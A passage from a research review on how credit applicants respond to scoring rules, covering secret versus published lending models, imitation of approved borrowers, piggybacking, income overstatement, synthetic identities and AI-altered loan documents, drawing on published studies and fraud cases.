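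Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision changes the enlargement set, E. They prove that everyone in E would have received approval under a public rule and receives a refusal under the hidden one. If the rule itself stays the same, secrecy therefore never wins anybody a loan. It costs the lender good borrowers and saves it from bad ones. If B is the share of all applicants who are in E and would default, then

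price of opacity = (P(E) − B) − B = P(E) − 2B.

Each of these would-be defaulters counts as an error under the public rule, so B cannot exceed err(f, f). The price is therefore positive whenever P(E) is more than twice err(f, f).

This guarantee is of little use in credit, where even good models make many mistakes. If a lender's public rule misjudged 20 percent of applicants, secrecy would have to misdirect more than 40 percent of all applicants for the theorem to apply. Below that level, the price of opacity can still be positive, but Ghalme and colleagues use a simulated population to show that it can also be negative.

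Another of their simulations used a bell-shaped distribution of applicants, half of whom were good. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each applicant saw only a few examples, and it levelled off at about 30 points with roughly 100 examples. The estimated rules were already almost indistinguishable from the real one at about 30 examples.

### The Prosper experiment

Ghalme and colleagues also tested the theory on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, whose data recorded social connections between users. They used six features, including the amount requested, available credit, share of card limits used and number of credit inquiries. They counted an applicant as good if Prosper had graded their credit B or better.

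An ordinary linear model classified 84 percent of requests correctly when nobody changed anything. A robust model, designed for applicants who respond strategically, did about as well when they knew its rule. But when each simulated applicant had to estimate the rule from a small random sample of other people's results, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, as much as if the applicants had not responded at all. Even with 4,096 examples each, far more than any real applicant would have, accuracy was still about 4 points lower than when applicants knew the rule.

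When the applicants saw 128 examples, some improved their records, while others changed them in seemingly arbitrary ways. When they saw 1,024, most changed them in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary, like the applicants who guessed 655.

People with little information lost the most. Among good applicants whom the lender would have approved under a public rule, about half missed out when they had seen only a few examples. Ghalme and colleagues then used Prosper's social network to illustrate how this could happen, assuming that users could see the records and outcomes of their friends and their friends' friends. They describe five users:

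- A well-connected user knew both successful and unsuccessful applicants, correctly concluded that no change was necessary, and got the loan.
- Another also qualified already but mostly knew people whom the lender had refused, so this user made an unnecessary change and still got the loan.
- A third would have qualified without any change. All but one of this user's contacts had failed, which led to such a poor estimate that the change itself caused a refusal.
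- A fourth was just below the boundary and knew some successful applicants, but made too small a change.
- A fifth had few connections and wrongly concluded that qualifying would cost too much.

The mix of outcomes people see therefore matters as well as the number, because someone who knows only rejected applicants has little idea what is enough to be approved. However, these cases were selected, so they don't show how common each problem would be.

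The experiment measures agreement with Prosper's grades, not repayment, and all the responses are simulated. Some, such as lengthening a credit history on demand, would be impossible in practice. The lender also set a stricter rule because it expected good applicants to work out how to meet it, then withheld the information they needed. If secrecy had stopped everyone from responding, the ordinary model would have kept its 84 percent accuracy. The results are a good argument against hiding a rule designed for informed applicants, but a weaker argument for publishing an ordinary credit model.

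### The dispute over secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that outsiders waste effort on changes that don't work, and the contest against hidden bank models supported it. It is also consistent with Ghalme and colleagues' proof that secrecy only turns approvals into refusals. A lender loses little from those refusals if its good customers qualify without changing anything.

Hardt and colleagues, whose 2016 paper introduced the standard model of strategic classification, write that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem" because information can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its outcomes. Even if a lender hides its formula, it has to tell applicants whether they got the loan.

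The two sides disagree partly because they assume different lenders. The contest's models didn't require good clients to do anything, so every successful change was a loss. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, good applicants have to improve their records to be approved, and secrecy makes that harder. Secrecy also leaves the lender unsure what applicants believe about the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who could predict those beliefs could learn a rule that accounts for them. Whether secrecy helps the lender therefore depends on whether the people who fall short are mostly good or bad risks, which none of these studies measures with real applicants.

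### Revealing part of the rule

A lender can also reveal only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who start with the same beliefs about which rule the lender uses. The lender then announces a set of possible rules that must include the real one. For example, it might name the most important features or say which ones it ignores. Applicants rule out all other rules and choose the change that maximises their estimated chance of approval minus the cost of making it.

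This example extends one of theirs. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200, applicants with 190 or more will repay, and certain approval is worth the effort of gaining 100 points. The real cutoff is 200, but applicants think it is 150 with 50 percent probability, 180 with 45 percent and 200 with 5 percent.

If the lender reveals that the cutoff is 200, everyone with 100 points or more moves up to 200, and 45 percent of all applicants get loans they won't repay. If the lender says nothing, applicants at 180 or above think they already have a 95 percent chance of getting a loan. Reaching 200 would add only 5 percentage points, which is worth at most 5 points of effort, so applicants from 195 up make the effort but good applicants between 190 and 195 don't. If the lender instead announces truthfully that the cutoff isn't 150, the estimated chance that it is 200 doubles to 10 percent, which makes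 it worth gaining up to 10 points. Everyone from 190 up then reaches 200, nobody below 190 does, and every decision is correct.

Partial disclosure is best here because the last step to 200 is worthwhile only for people who are already close. In the original example, applicants consider only 180 and 200, so saying nothing would work just as well. The lender also relies on applicants being mistaken, since even after the announcement they believe the real cutoff has only a 10 percent chance of being correct. That belief would be hard to sustain if they could see that everyone with 180 to 199 points was failing. The lender also needs to know what applicants believe, and even then Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement can be computationally intractable. They give efficient solutions for when applicants consider all the possible cutoffs equally likely.

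The best announcement also depends on how applicants deal with uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) assume that people make a change only if it would get them approved under every rule the lender has announced. If the lender announced "180 or 200", all such applicants from 100 up would aim for 200, exactly as if the lender had revealed the cutoff.

Hikri and Rosenfeld find that when applicants are cautious, a lender can gain more by leaving them uncertain about the weights than about the cutoff alone. They tested this on artificial data that an ordinary linear rule could not separate. A model that ignored strategic behaviour was right 62.9 percent of the time, and a robust model with a public rule was right 88.4 percent of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5 percent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2 percent. Applicants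 had to be strong in several respects to satisfy all three rules, which kept out many of the bad ones.

The data were designed to show this benefit, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about credit. On other artificial data, the burden on good applicants of securing approval first fell and then rose as the lender announced more possible rules. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) similarly finds that differences between groups can be smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure, at least when applicants treat noisy information about the rule as accurate.

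### When the lender keeps changing its rule

These models cover a single round of decisions, but lenders revise their rules as they see who defaults. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a lender that decides on one applicant after another and learns from its mistakes. If the lender hides its current rule, applicants respond to a weighted average of its past rules. The latest of these has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, with γ between 0 and 1.

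Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The factor is 2 if applicants' memories fade quickly (γ = 0.5) and 10 if they fade more slowly (γ = 0.9). One interpretation is that a lender that corrects its rule must then wait for applicants' beliefs to catch up. In other cases, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of k_in, the largest number of original records that applicants could turn into the same altered record. If 50 kinds of applicant can end up with the same record, the lender has trouble telling which kind it misjudged.

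Part of this harm arises because applicants who can't win approval alter their records anyway. If they do so under a public rule, the factor k_in appears there too. A hidden rule makes such changes more likely, because applicants can't tell when they have no chance.

These limits apply to the worst case, so a typical lender could do much better. The proofs assume that the lender doesn't randomise, and that some rule would judge everyone correctly once they had responded to it, which no credit model comes close to doing. They also assume that applicants know every past rule in full, as students might when universities publish last year's admission cutoffs, whereas borrowers see only past decisions. The result does show that a lender that is still learning cannot assume secrecy will protect it.

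### Copying people who were approved

Applicants can also skip estimating the rule and imitate someone who got the loan. A perfect copy of an approved record would get the same score from any fixed model, however complicated. But applicants can't copy a bureau file without using someone else's identity, so most imitation is partial. A partial copy may include features that had nothing to do with the approval and omit the one that decided it.

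Copying a successful applicant may or may not make a borrower safer. Suppose the 640-point applicant owes $6,000 on a $10,000 limit, and a friend who uses 40 percent of their limit has just received a loan. The applicant could reach 40 percent by repaying $2,000 or by opening a new card with a $5,000 limit. Either would add 20 points in the invented model, but with the new card the applicant would still owe $6,000.

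*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models unqualified applicants who choose between copying the features of qualified people, which may be detected, and trying to become qualified, which may fail. They know the odds but not the exact score that either choice will produce.

Suppose 80 percent of qualified people pass the cutoff, and half of those who try to improve but fail also pass. If 30 percent of attempts succeed, someone who tries to improve has a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59 percent chance of approval. Someone who fakes has an 80 percent chance of passing the cutoff, but only a 40 percent chance of approval if the lender detects half of all fakes. Improving is then the better choice unless faking takes much less money or effort. If the lender detects only a tenth of fakes, the faker's chance of approval rises to 72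 percent and faking becomes more attractive.

A higher cutoff always makes unqualified applicants more likely to fake if efforts to improve are likely enough to succeed or detection is good enough, because improving loses its advantage when hardly anyone passes. Xie and colleagues tested different cutoffs using real distributions of FICO scores and assumed costs. Under a cutoff that ignored strategic behaviour, 33 percent of unqualified white applicants and 51 percent of unqualified Black applicants would have chosen to fake. A lender that anticipated their choices reduced these shares to 21 and 28 percent. When it also gave extra weight to successful improvement, which lowered the cutoffs, the shares fell to about 14 and 16 percent, and the lender's gains from lending were only slightly smaller.

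People can also copy someone else's strategy instead of their record. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025), strategies with above-average payoffs become more common among borrowers and lenders. When moderate lenders couldn't detect faking, the simulated market usually ended up with strict lenders, good borrowers who paid extra to prove themselves, and bad borrowers who all faked.

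The outcome improved when strict lenders told unsuccessful applicants how they could qualify. When the market started with an even mix of strategies, all the bad borrowers eventually improved instead of faking, although good borrowers still paid extra. From some other starting points, the market cycled. Lenders relaxed their standards, faking spread, lenders became stricter, and borrowers started improving again. This result is more hopeful about explanations than Bauer and colleagues' warning about borrowers who change only the visible variables. But Couto and colleagues assume that strict lenders catch every fake, so an explanation can help only borrowers who really improve.

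*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants who imitate approved people without becoming more likely to repay. Each refused applicant looks for similar people who were approved and changes to resemble one of them if the change is worth the effort. Applicants who can't see any such person do nothing. The tests included two credit datasets, and the lender's model was designed to favor treating similar people alike. Models trained to resist applicants who respond individually typically lost 2 to 4 percent in accuracy when applicants imitated each other. Training on simulated imitation recovered accuracy.

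Lv and colleagues also report that more refused applicants gained approval through imitation than by responding individually to the rule. This is surprising, because someone who knew the rule and faced the same costs could always make the same change as an imitator. The advantage probably comes from how the experiment set up the two strategies. However, imitators do benefit when a lender prefers to treat similar people alike, because they can succeed without matching an approved record exactly.

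## What borrowers and intermediaries do to credit files and applications

To improve their chances of getting credit, applicants repay debts, join other people's accounts to benefit from their credit histories, dispute entries in their bureau files and overstate their incomes. Some fraud groups apply in the names of people who don't exist. The best evidence comes from US mortgages made before the 2008 financial crisis, because researchers can compare what borrowers claimed with tax data, property records and later defaults. Evidence on newer practices, such as altering documents with AI, comes mainly from surveys, ongoing investigations and companies that sell fraud prevention.

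### Repaying card debt

The simplest way to raise a score is to owe less. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, give an idea of how much card debt matters. They worked at the US Federal Reserve Board, which had a nationally representative sample of credit records from June 2003 and had built a scoring model to imitate commercial ones. The model's scores are percentiles, so a person with 25 points scores at least as high as a quarter of the population. These points are not comparable with FICO points.

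Among the 232,467 people in the sample with enough credit history to score, those who used less than a quarter of their card limits averaged 72.4 points. The average was 53.5 for people who used 25 to 49 percent, 40.3 for 50 to 74 percent, and 26.6 for 75 percent or more. People who had cards but owed nothing on them averaged 66.1, slightly less than those who used under a quarter of their limits.

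An applicant who went from heavy to light card use would probably gain much less than the 46-point difference between the two groups, because heavy users also tend to have other problems. In the part of the sample for which Avery and colleagues report late payments, people who used at least 75 percent of their limits were behind on 7.1 percent of their own accounts, compared with 0.2 percent for people who used less than 25 percent. Repaying a card lowers its balance within a month or so, but the late payments stay in the file.

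Repaying debt is lawful even if the applicant does it only to raise their score. Whether it makes them a safer borrower depends on what they do afterwards. If someone uses savings to repay $4,000 on a credit card before applying for a mortgage, then runs the balance up again, the lender's information was accurate at the time of the application but soon went out of date.

### Borrowed credit histories

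A cardholder can add an "authorised user", who can use the account but isn't liable for the debt. Card issuers usually report the account's whole history to the credit bureaus for the authorised user too, including the period before that person was added. Someone with no credit history can therefore acquire years of on-time payments at once. Parents do this for their children. In the Federal Reserve sample, 35 percent of people had at least one authorised-user account.

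In 2007, companies began selling the same arrangement to strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. The customer pays to join the account of someone with a good credit record but never receives the card or its number.

Scoring companies could not simply ignore authorised users who were strangers to the account holder, because bureau files don't distinguish them from spouses. Since 1975, Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required lenders to report accounts for spouses who are authorised users and to consider those accounts when available. The rule was designed to help married women, who had complained that bureaus recorded joint accounts only in their husbands' names. According to America's Credit Unions' *Authorized Users on Credit Cards and Credit Reporting*, the regulation doesn't appear to require lenders to report other authorised users, so the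 loophole exists partly because lenders report them anyway.

To estimate how much piggybacking could achieve, Avery and colleagues added an imaginary account to every record in their sample. It dated from 1987, had a limit of $15,000 and a balance of $1, and had never had a late payment. Scores rose by 6.9 points on average, but the gains varied a great deal:

- People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9.
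- People with no more than two accounts of their own went from 44.6 to 64.0 points.
- More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved into the next category, near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers became prime.
- Of the subprime borrowers with two or more late payments in the past two years, only 7.9 percent reached near-prime.

A borrowed history is thus most useful to people the model knows little about, and does much less to hide a bad record. It can also change several features at once. The 640-point applicant in the invented example owes $6,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. The imaginary account would raise the debt to $6,001 and the total limit to $25,000, so the share of the limit in use would fall from 60 to 24 percent. A model that counted the account would give the applicant 676 points, although the applicant had repaid nothing.

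These gains are close to an upper limit, because few real accounts are as old and as large as the imaginary one. People's existing authorised-user accounts raised their scores by only 0.49 points on average, with a median effect of zero. Avery and colleagues could not tell how many people were piggybacking, because bureau files do not distinguish strangers who pay to be added to an account from relatives. They also had no data on whether piggybackers defaulted more often than their new scores predicted.

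In response, Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, revised its model to give authorised-user accounts less weight, and the rival VantageScore left them out. Avery and colleagues tested leaving them out by rebuilding their own model without these accounts. They measured accuracy by the largest gap, at any score, between the share of bad borrowers who were below that score and the share of good borrowers who were. The gap fell only from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points.

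Removing authorised-user accounts, an input that outsiders could change, barely reduced accuracy overall, but some honest borrowers would lose out. Among authorised users with no more than two accounts of their own, scores fell by 5.2 points on average, even though the authorised-user accounts did help to predict repayment for this group. In the contest between attackers and defenders of bank models, by contrast, a model restricted to features that attackers couldn't change was much less accurate.

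### Disputes over accurate entries

US consumers have a right to dispute errors in their credit files. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete an entry that it cannot verify. Credit repair firms file these disputes for paying customers. Disputing a wrong entry makes the file more accurate, but an accurate record of a missed payment can also disappear, for example if the lender that reported it doesn't reply in time.

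Deleting one entry can have a large effect on a score because some models use separate scorecards for people with and without serious credit problems. The Federal Reserve model assigned people with more than two accounts to a "dirty" scorecard if they had been at least 90 days late on an account, had a bankruptcy or similar public record, or had more than $50 in debts with collection agencies. If a person has only one such entry, removing it moves them to the "clean" scorecard, which scores everything else in the file differently, so the change in score is difficult to predict even for someone who knows the deleted entry's weight.

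The Credit Repair Organizations Act prohibits misleading statements to bureaus and lenders about a consumer's creditworthiness, and bars credit repair firms from charging before they have done the promised work. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued a Texas credit repair business, accusing it of filing false identity theft reports to get negative entries removed. Cases like this show that some firms go beyond correcting errors, but they don't establish how many accurate entries disappear or how the customers later repay. The firms' claims about higher scores are weak evidence of either, since scores also recover as old problems age.

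### Overstated income

Before 2008, many US lenders offered "low-documentation" mortgages, known in the industry as "liar's loans," for which they did little to verify what borrowers told them.

Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar’s Loan?*, measured the lying at a bank that was among the ten largest US mortgage lenders in 2006. They had all 721,767 loans that the bank made between January 2004 and February 2008, including everything that the bank knew about each borrower. Since they did not know the true incomes of low-documentation borrowers, they estimated them from borrowers who had to prove theirs. They first calculated how verified income varied with credit score, age, sex, race, neighbourhood income, local unemployment and year. They then used the result to predict the income of each low-documentation borrower:

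estimated exaggeration = reported income − predicted income.

On average, low-documentation borrowers reported 28.7 percent more income than predicted, or $1,830 more a month. The median exaggeration was 20 percent. Both figures include borrowers who told the truth. If half of all the borrowers did, the rest must have overstated their income by about 57 percent on average.

The estimate depends on the assumption that people who chose low-documentation loans did not truly earn more than similar people who proved their income. This seems reasonable for employees, because proving a high income usually gets a borrower better terms. It is less plausible for the self-employed, who may have high incomes but no payslips, so Jiang and colleagues left them out. The method also cannot identify individual liars, because the borrower characteristics explained only 6.9 percent of the variation in verified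 incomes. A person who reports much more than predicted may simply have a good job.

Later defaults support the interpretation that many low-documentation borrowers were lying about their incomes. Among borrowers with verified incomes, those who earned more than predicted were slightly less likely to fall behind on their payments. Among low-documentation borrowers, those who reported more than predicted were more likely to fall behind. For these borrowers, an increase of one standard deviation in unexplained income was associated with a rise in the delinquency rate of 4.0 percentage points for loans from independent brokers, 3.0 points for loans from brokers with a long-term relationship with the bank, and 1.0 point for the bank's own loans.

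Most of the rise for independent brokers came from the terms of the loan. When Jiang and colleagues compared borrowers with similar loans, the rise shrank from 4.0 to 1.4 points, mainly because people who reported higher incomes had qualified for larger loans. Experiments that count only changed decisions miss cases where a borrower whom the bank would have approved anyway uses a false income to borrow more than they can repay.

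Jiang and colleagues suspect that some brokers tolerated or encouraged false incomes, but they cannot tell from their data whose idea it was. The bank also knowingly accepted weaker borrowers from brokers, and characteristics it could see, such as lower credit scores, accounted for about three quarters of the difference in delinquency between broker loans and the bank's own loans.

The lender was also unusual. Low-documentation loans made up 70 percent of its business, compared with 20 percent in a large commercial database of US mortgages, so its record is weak evidence of how common overstated incomes were nationally. *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* attributes most of the additional risk in low-documentation loans to borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to, and finds that these borrowers were more likely to exaggerate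 it.

Mian and Sufi, in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, looked for the same behaviour across 3,014 US zip codes that contained about 35 percent of the population. For each zip code, they calculated

buyer income overstatement = growth in income on mortgage applications − growth in income reported to the tax authority.

Between 2002 and 2005, the income reported on applications grew by an average of 6.5 percent a year, two percentage points faster than income in the tax data. The comparison is imperfect because the applications cover home buyers and the tax data cover all residents. Adelino, Schoar and Severino, whose work Mian and Sufi dispute, had treated the incomes on applications as real, which would mean that richer people were moving into poorer areas.

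Mian and Sufi give several reasons to doubt this. A national survey of people who had recently bought a home with a mortgage suggested that their real income fell by more than 0.5 percent a year between 2000 and 2005, while mortgage applications implied a rise of 3.7 percent a year over the same period. People who moved into zip codes with high overstatement did not have better credit scores than the residents already there. Defaults in these zip codes also rose steeply from 2005 to 2007, and wages grew about three percentage points a year more slowly from 2005 to 2012 in areas near the top of the overstatement ranking than in areas near the bottom.

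This is strong evidence that false incomes were common enough to distort national statistics. How many applicants lied is less clear, since a few large lies or many small ones could produce a two-point difference in growth.

### Assets, occupancy and second mortgages

Some misreporting can be detected from the distribution of reported figures, without outside data. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above round-number thresholds than just below. If true assets vary smoothly, about as many borrowers should have $99,000 as $101,000, so an excess above $100,000 suggests that some borrowers overstated their assets to reach the threshold.

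In a sample where 20 percent of borrowers fell behind on their payments, those who reported assets above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to do so. Where the lender had not verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. The few thousand dollars separating the two groups cannot explain differences this large. Lying about assets seems to indicate other problems that the lender couldn't see.

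The pattern is also rare evidence of how applicants choose a false figure. They may have believed that lenders look for a round number, or they may just have picked one that sounded good, and neither requires any knowledge of a model. Misreporting was most frequent in areas with low financial literacy or little social capital, where applicants also seem unlikely to reverse-engineer a credit score.

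Other studies checked loan records against property data and often found two kinds of misreporting. A buyer may claim to live in a home that is really an investment, because lenders charge less for loans on owner-occupied homes. The loan record may also omit a second mortgage. Suppose a $200,000 home has a reported mortgage of $160,000, or 80 percent of its value. If it also has an undisclosed second mortgage of $40,000, the owner has no equity to lose.

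Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, examined US mortgages that private firms had bundled and sold to investors. They looked for false occupancy claims, unreported second mortgages and inflated appraisals, and found at least one of these in about 48 percent of the loans. Misreported loans were 51 percent more likely to become delinquent, so if 20 percent of otherwise similar loans became delinquent, about 30 percent of the misreported ones would. The researchers combined loan records with databases of home values and property transactions for 2002 to 2011, according to *Misreporting in securitized loans*, from Emory's Goizueta Business School.

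*Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans* (2016), the CFA Institute's summary of the study for investment professionals, suggests that 48 percent may be a lower bound because the researchers did not count false incomes. That is right for misreporting of all kinds but not for lies by borrowers, since an appraiser decides what a house is worth and a lender can drop a second mortgage from a record that the borrower filled in correctly.

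Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, studied what sellers told investors about borrowers' housing equity. They found false information about 7 to 14 percent of loans, which defaulted 70 percent more often than similar loans. They think the misreporting probably happened late in the chain of firms between borrower and investor. Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, studied loans that lenders had kept on their own books. They found that more than 40 percent of second mortgages were missing from the records, and conclude that lenders were responsible at an early stage. The two papers' percentages are not comparable, because the first is a share of loans and the second is a share of second mortgages.

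If intermediaries introduced the error after approval, the lender's scoring model may have received the correct information, and only the investors were misled. Such cases make manipulation by applicants look more widespread than it was. The Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation or a failure in due diligence* (2013) instead interprets the misreporting rate for occupancy mainly as a sign of how little lenders checked. It also argues that investors were already sceptical of the data and forecast defaults fairly accurately.

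### Synthetic identities

A synthetic identity combines personal information, often both real and invented, into a person who doesn't exist. Fraud groups use it to open accounts, build a credit history and eventually borrow money that nobody will repay. Some use children's details. McClallen (2026) reports one such case, still an allegation, in *Father, Son Indicted in $2.2M Synthetic Identity Fraud Scheme Targeting Children*.

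Unlike the altered records in machine-learning experiments, a synthetic identity's credit record can be accurate, because the accounts exist and somebody made the payments on time. The model correctly scores a good payment record, but the identity attached to that record is false. Domain constraints offer no protection, because a record produced by real accounts satisfies them all.

Estimates of the damage differ so much that they can hardly refer to the same thing.

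| Estimated losses | What the figure covers | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion in 2016 | US lenders | Federal Reserve white paper |
| $1.8 billion in 2020, over $3.1 billion projected for 2026 | US unsecured credit, such as cards and personal loans | Mitek and Datos Insights |
| Over $35 billion in 2023 | Synthetic identity fraud, without a breakdown | FiVerity, an anti-fraud platform |

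The first figure comes from Digital Transactions' *How IDs Invented out of Whole Cloth Have Become a Fast-Growing Scourge*, the second from CFO Dive, and the third from the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025). The Boston Fed only repeats the $35 billion figure, though its appearance on a central bank's website lends it some authority. The 2016 estimate is the most useful for judging scale because it comes with an average loss of $15,000 per incident. Dividing the total by this average gives about 400,000 incidents in a year.

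Lenders have trouble counting losses from invented borrowers because no victim complains. When such a borrower stops paying, the lender sees what looks like an ordinary default, and whether it is counted as fraud depends on how thoroughly someone investigates.

The Federal Reserve warns that generative AI lets criminals create realistic synthetic identities faster and apply for accounts on a larger scale. It also cites an outside report that such fraud increased eightfold worldwide between 2024 and 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast for US unsecured credit, which implies growth of less than 10 percent a year between 2020 and 2026. The eightfold figure may count attempts, most of which fail, or it may reflect better detection. Neither figure measures how much of the growth is due to AI.

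### Documents made with AI

Lenders that verify income usually ask for payslips or bank statements. Editing one convincingly used to require some skill with design software, but AI tools have mostly removed that need.

The most quoted figure on how many borrowers do this comes from an Australian online survey, commissioned by the research platform OurTop10 and run by the polling company PureProfile. Of the 1,018 respondents, 18 percent said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) lists the types of document: 10 percent reported doing so with bank statements, 9 percent with employment documents, 6 percent with payslips or other proof of income, and 3 percent with a rival lender's interest rate offer. Respondents could name more than one type.

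The headline of Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) goes further than the survey. The article itself explains that the results don't separate people who used AI to prepare truthful documents from those who falsified them. Both articles paraphrase the question as whether people had used AI to "create or alter" documents. Someone who had a chatbot draft a letter about their job, or put genuine bank data into a table, could truthfully answer yes. People who had committed fraud might answer no, even in an anonymous survey.

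The results by age raise a further doubt. Fifty-six percent of Generation Z and 36 percent of millennials said they had used AI in this way, compared with 18 percent of the whole sample. If the sample contained equal numbers of each, the two groups could make up at most 39 percent of it, even if nobody older had used AI. That seems low for a nationally representative sample, as Martin describes it, but could be right for a sample of borrowers, as Information Age describes it. The survey is reasonable evidence that many borrowers now use AI somewhere in their loan paperwork, but not of how many lied.

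AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, analysed data from ten major banks in a project called Operation Claw. In *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders*, it reports potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent loans, mostly for properties in Sydney. The applications contained inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs, and invented or unverifiable business activity. The same brokers, accountants and law firms appeared repeatedly. These findings concern false documents in general, and AUSTRAC gives no figure for those made with AI. *Mortgage fraud* (Rigby and Shackell, 2026), a law firm's overview of publicly reported cases, lists AI-generated and digitally altered payslips, income statements and tax returns, along with stolen identities, shell companies and help from bank employees.

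Press estimates are much higher than AUSTRAC's. MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud* cites the *Australian Financial Review* for an exposure of at least A$4 billion at the five largest banks. The initial figure was A$1 billion and covered only Commonwealth Bank. Exposure may include every loan under suspicion, which would explain part of the difference from AUSTRAC's figure. A$4 billion is only 0.16 percent of the mortgage market, which MPA puts at A$2.5 trillion. But investigators can count only the fraud they have found, and these loans were still under investigation in late 2026.

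Some of these loans might never default. AUSTRAC found cases of mortgages being repaid with money from abroad or from third parties, and Rigby and Shackell point out that money launderers who repay on time can look like good customers. The stated income is false in such cases, but the model correctly predicts repayment, so the application is not an adversarial example under the strict definition, which requires a misclassification.

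Banks disagree about who is to blame for mortgage fraud. The chief executive of ANZ told a parliamentary hearing that most of the mortgage fraud in the bank's review had come through brokers (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Matos claims ‘majority’ of mortgage fraud stems from broker channel*). The head of Commonwealth Bank instead pointed to technology and other groups of customers as part of the problem (Ell, 2026, *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate*). Brokers arrange most Australian home loans, so they could account for most of the fraud without being any less honest than other channels. A fair comparison would need the fraud rate per application for each channel. Accountants have also come under suspicion. National Australia Bank referred several parties to the authorities over an alleged syndicate that targeted the big banks (Brownlee, 2026, *NAB investigation reveals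 involvement of accountants in major loan fraud*).

### Where adjustment becomes fraud

In US law, the legality of these tactics depends mostly on whether somebody knowingly makes a false statement. An applicant who repays $2,000 of card debt before applying may report the lower balance, but reporting it without having repaid anything is a federal crime if the purpose is to influence a bank or mortgage lender. The maximum penalty is 30 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the lender lost money or even believed the statement.

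Borrowed credit histories are harder to classify. The bureau file correctly lists the customer as an authorised user, but the customer is a stranger to the account holder and was added only to look like a safer borrower. When Avery and colleagues wrote in 2010, the FTC had taken no action against companies that sold these arrangements. In 2020 it sued one such company over inflated promises and advance fees.

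Altering a payslip or bank statement to mislead a lender is fraud, though using AI to lay out true information is not in itself fraudulent. OurTop10 warned Australian borrowers that a lender who discovers the alteration can decline the application or demand immediate repayment of the loan, and that the borrower could face criminal charges.

Actual sentences are well below the US maximum, and the published examples involve organised schemes, not single applicants who exaggerated their salaries. Newsroom America's *Buffalo Man Sentenced to 87 Months for $8.7M Fraud Using Stolen Identities* (2026) describes a business consultant who submitted hundreds of false financing applications between 2019 and 2023. He used the identities of at least 63 people, most of them from his own client businesses, and deceived at least 23 lenders. He used some of the money to make payments on earlier loans, which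 kept them from defaulting and delayed discovery. A court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison and ordered him to repay about $8.75 million to 57 victims.

CBS News' *Detroit man sentenced for 5-year identity theft and credit card fraud scheme* reports a five-year sentence. The US Department of Justice's *New Jersey Co-Conspirator Sentenced for Role in Scheme to Fraudulently Obtain Loans* (2026) concerns a conspiracy that obtained more than $35 million in government-backed business loans to buy hotels. In Australia, AUSTRAC has referred suspected brokers to the authorities (Tchetchenian, 2026, *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe*). According to AUSTRAC's statement, banks have ended some customer relationships.

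### Whether anyone has used a surrogate model

None of these prosecutions, official statements or studies describes anyone training a surrogate model to plan a loan application. The Australian cases do involve AI, but only to produce documents.

One likely reason is that the people involved did not need a surrogate. They made changes that obviously help an applicant, such as a higher income, more assets or a longer history of punctual payments. They could have used a surrogate to estimate how large a change to make, but many lenders publish limits on debt relative to income, and brokers see which applications succeed. Making a false figure believable was harder, and a model trained on old loan data doesn't help with that.

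The absence of known cases is still only moderate evidence that nobody does this. Investigators find fraud through false documents, repeated names and defaults, which wouldn't show how somebody chose the numbers. A surrogate trained on public data leaves no trace at the lender, so investigators would probably discover it only if police searched a suspect's computer or a member of the group talked.

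## What manipulation costs and when it pays

Forging a payslip or repaying a card early only makes sense if the loan is worth the effort. Most experiments on loan data leave this trade-off out. They allow any change to a record up to a fixed distance, as if all changes of the same size took the same effort.

### Why distance is not cost

Zeng and colleagues' cap on changes to a Lending Club loan was equivalent to about $6,200 of annual income, $840 of loan amount or 2.4 percentage points of the card limit in use. The experiment treats all these changes as equal, but an applicant with a $10,000 card limit needs $240 in cash to reduce card use by that much, while asking for a smaller loan means doing without $840. Writing a higher income on the form takes no money, although it may require a false document and can lead to prosecution.

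Distance is also the same in both directions, even though an applicant needs money to lower a card balance and can raise it just by spending. And if the cap applies to each feature separately, an attacker can change nine features as freely as one, whereas a real applicant has to pay for all nine changes.

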